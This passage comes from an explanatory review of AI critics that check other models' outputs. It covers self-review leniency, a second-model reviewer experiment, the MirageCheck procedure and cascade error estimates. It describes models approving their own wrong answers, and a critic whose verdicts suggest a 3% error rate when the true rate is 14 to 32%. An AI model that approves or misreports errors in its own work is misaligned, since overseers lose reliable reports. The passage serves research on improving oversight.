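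In a cascade, every rejection means paying for a new answer from the expensive model, so a critic that rejects nearly half of the answers removes much of the saving. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a developer can't have both a small blind spot and a low cost, but their evidence shows this trade-off only for the models and problems they tested. If a wrong answer does serious harm, catching it may be worth the expense of replacing a few correct answers as well.

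### Fresh sessions and second models

The research on causes suggests that a fresh context should reduce a model's leniency towards its own turn, and that a different model should help with errors that come from the generator's weights. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested both remedies in one experiment.

The material was ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean and listed in Song's records as the work of Claude Opus 4.6. Each piece contained five planted errors, such as a false statement or a missing function, for a total of 150. Reviewers looked for errors under ten different setups. The reviewers were the model that had written the material, working in either the same session or a new one, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

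Starting a new session made little difference. Song scores reviews with F1, a measure that rewards both finding the planted errors and not reporting others. The original model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The new-session reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changes two things. A second review in the same session clearly hurt, scoring only 21.7%.

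Using a second model as a reviewer looks more promising. One review by the original model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two new-session reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7%). The difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

But GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. A fair test compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, which Song could do for 29 of the 30 pieces of work. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors in them, and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference of 4.1 percentage points could be chance, since its interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3. The experiment therefore doesn't show that mixing models helps more than using the stronger model for both reviews.

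Song also reports problems with the measurements. The original model's three new-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends heavily on which run is used, and the headline comparison used one of the better combinations. Software determined whether a reviewer had found an error. It could give credit for naming the right line even if the complaint was about something else, and nobody checked its results by hand. It also looked for Korean keywords, although 20 of the original model's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, which may have hidden some of that model's successes and made the mixed pair look better by comparison.

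The records of the original model's reviews are also incomplete. Software transcribed them without keeping the raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in a folder, but nobody recorded which folder. None of its reports mentions the answer key, but it could still have had access to it. Repeating the experiment carefully could change these results in either direction.

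Some details are still useful for planning such a repetition. The original model did best on code (40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4), while GPT-5.4 did best on tutorials (42.1%, compared with 24.5% for the original model). Song didn't test these differences for significance. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0%, less than the original model did in either kind of session. Using a cheap critic from another company can therefore do more harm through its lower ability than good through added variety.

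A different model also makes errors of its own. By Song's automatic classification, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer objected that a tool or feature didn't exist, when it did exist but was missing from the reviewer's training. A developer can reduce such false alarms by letting the critic look things up.

Rajput and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what independent critics could achieve. A single simulated critic accepted 76% of wrong answers. When four critics had unrelated blind spots and any one of them could reject an answer, the figure fell to 40%. Real models are less independent than these simulated critics, so the result roughly indicates the value of finding critics that fail differently but doesn't predict how four commercial models would perform.

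### What to withhold from the critic

Withholding information from the critic is another obvious remedy, but the results depend heavily on what the developer hides and when.

Song hid the original request from the outside reviewers, so they had to judge the work on its own merits. The F1 scores of the two Gemini models rose by 2 to 3 points, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Much of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash disappeared when Song counted its failed sessions as reviews that found nothing. In ordinary use, hiding the request also keeps reviewers from catching some mistakes, such as an agent cancelling a desk when the customer asked to cancel a lamp.

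Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer instead, and their models mostly repeated their mistakes. Directing the models to the relevant evidence didn't reliably help either. When the researchers cropped each image to the region that mattered, the models accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Even with the relevant part of the image and no proposed answer to influence them, the models couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

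In a further test, the researchers asked the model whether a marked area lay to the left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it, with and without one true measurement. The measurement helped only when it distinguished the proposed answer from its alternative. The model reached a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without a measurement, 57% with one that settled the question, and 44% with one that was true but irrelevant because it was along the wrong axis.

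#### Contrast, measure, bind

Jin and colleagues turned this finding into a procedure called MirageCheck, which re-examines answers that an ordinary check has accepted. It uses the same model throughout, in separate contexts that each receive only part of the information. Suppose the model has said that an abnormality is in the left lung.

The model first answers the question again without access to its earlier answer, and this time answers "the right lung." In the contrast step, it receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as which side of the chest the abnormality is on. In the measure step, a new call receives the image and this question but neither answer, and records what the image shows. In the bind step, another call receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, with no indication of which is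 under review, and picks the answer the observation supports. The original answer remains accepted only if this call picks it.

The new answer only helps define what to look for and doesn't count as evidence against the old one. A model that has made a mistake is bad at detecting it, but may still be able to answer a narrower question correctly. The separation also keeps the model from distorting its observation to fit an answer it already favours.

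MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from about 72% to between 40% and 45%. We give a range because two of the paper's tables report different averages. The improvement over the best competing method was 14.6 percentage points in one table and 19.4 in the other.

It came with more false alarms. On one collection of questions, for which Jin and colleagues give both rates, the catch rate rose from 28% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 15% to 31%. Averaged over all the collections, balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, rose from about 55% to about 60%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the improved critic isn't good.

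Several controls suggest that the structure of the procedure matters. Withdrawing approval at random, as often as the full procedure did, made balanced accuracy slightly worse. Withdrawing it whenever the model's second attempt disagreed with its first reduced the share of wrong answers accepted on that same collection from 72% to 65%, while the full procedure reduced it to 40%. MirageCheck uses about nine calls per question, so the researchers also compared it with a vote among nine ordinary checks, which mostly agree with one another because they share the same blind spot. In the cases where every method gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%.

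Hiding the answers during measurement accounted for only part of the gain. When the model could see both answers while it looked at the image, it accepted about 3 percentage points more wrong answers. Revealing which answer was under review in the bind step made a difference of about 1 point, which could be chance. Turning a broad question into a specific one probably accounted for more of the gain.

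After the five-turn loop, accuracy was 41.3% with MirageCheck, almost the same as at the start, compared with 38.6% with ordinary review. The procedure stopped review from lowering accuracy but didn't make it useful for correcting errors. It also barely helped MedGemma, the model most prone to accepting its own errors. On three of the five collections, MedGemma approved wrong answers at some point in the loop more often than before.

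The same idea applies outside medicine. When an agent proposes cancelling one of two possible orders, a reviewer could write down the detail that distinguishes them, such as the delivery date. A new model call could then read that date from the record without being told which order the agent chose. Having ordinary code read the date would be better still, because it would replace a second judgement by the same model with a check that works differently, as in Littlewood and Miller's analysis.

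### Measuring how much two models miss together

Developers can measure shared blind spots if they have a set of outputs with known errors. They count how many errors each critic misses and how many both miss. If the misses are independent, then

expected number missed by both = (missed by A × missed by B) / total errors.

In the main run of Song's experiment, the original model missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, the two models would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. Adding a second model still helped, because the better reviewer alone missed 86. It helped less than the models' separate catch rates would suggest, as was the case for the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

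Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the generator's own, so a developer also needs to test the critic on real ones. Given Khullar and colleagues' results, the critic should judge fresh output from the actual generator, placed where it would normally appear in the conversation. Otherwise, the test can miss the leniency that appears only when a model reviews what it has just done.

A critic's own verdicts can't reveal a system's true error rate. Rajput and colleagues trained a small model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected, and used GPT-4o mini's verdicts to estimate the cascade's error rate. The estimate stayed near 3% throughout, but the true rate, measured against the correct answers, varied between 14% and 32%. The training had made the small model worse, and the critic accepted many of its new mistakes. The exact changes in the error rate come from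 one training run, but the gap is far too large to be a measurement error. A person who checked 100 of the delivered answers at random would have found about 14 to 32 wrong ones, compared with the three predicted from the critic's verdicts.
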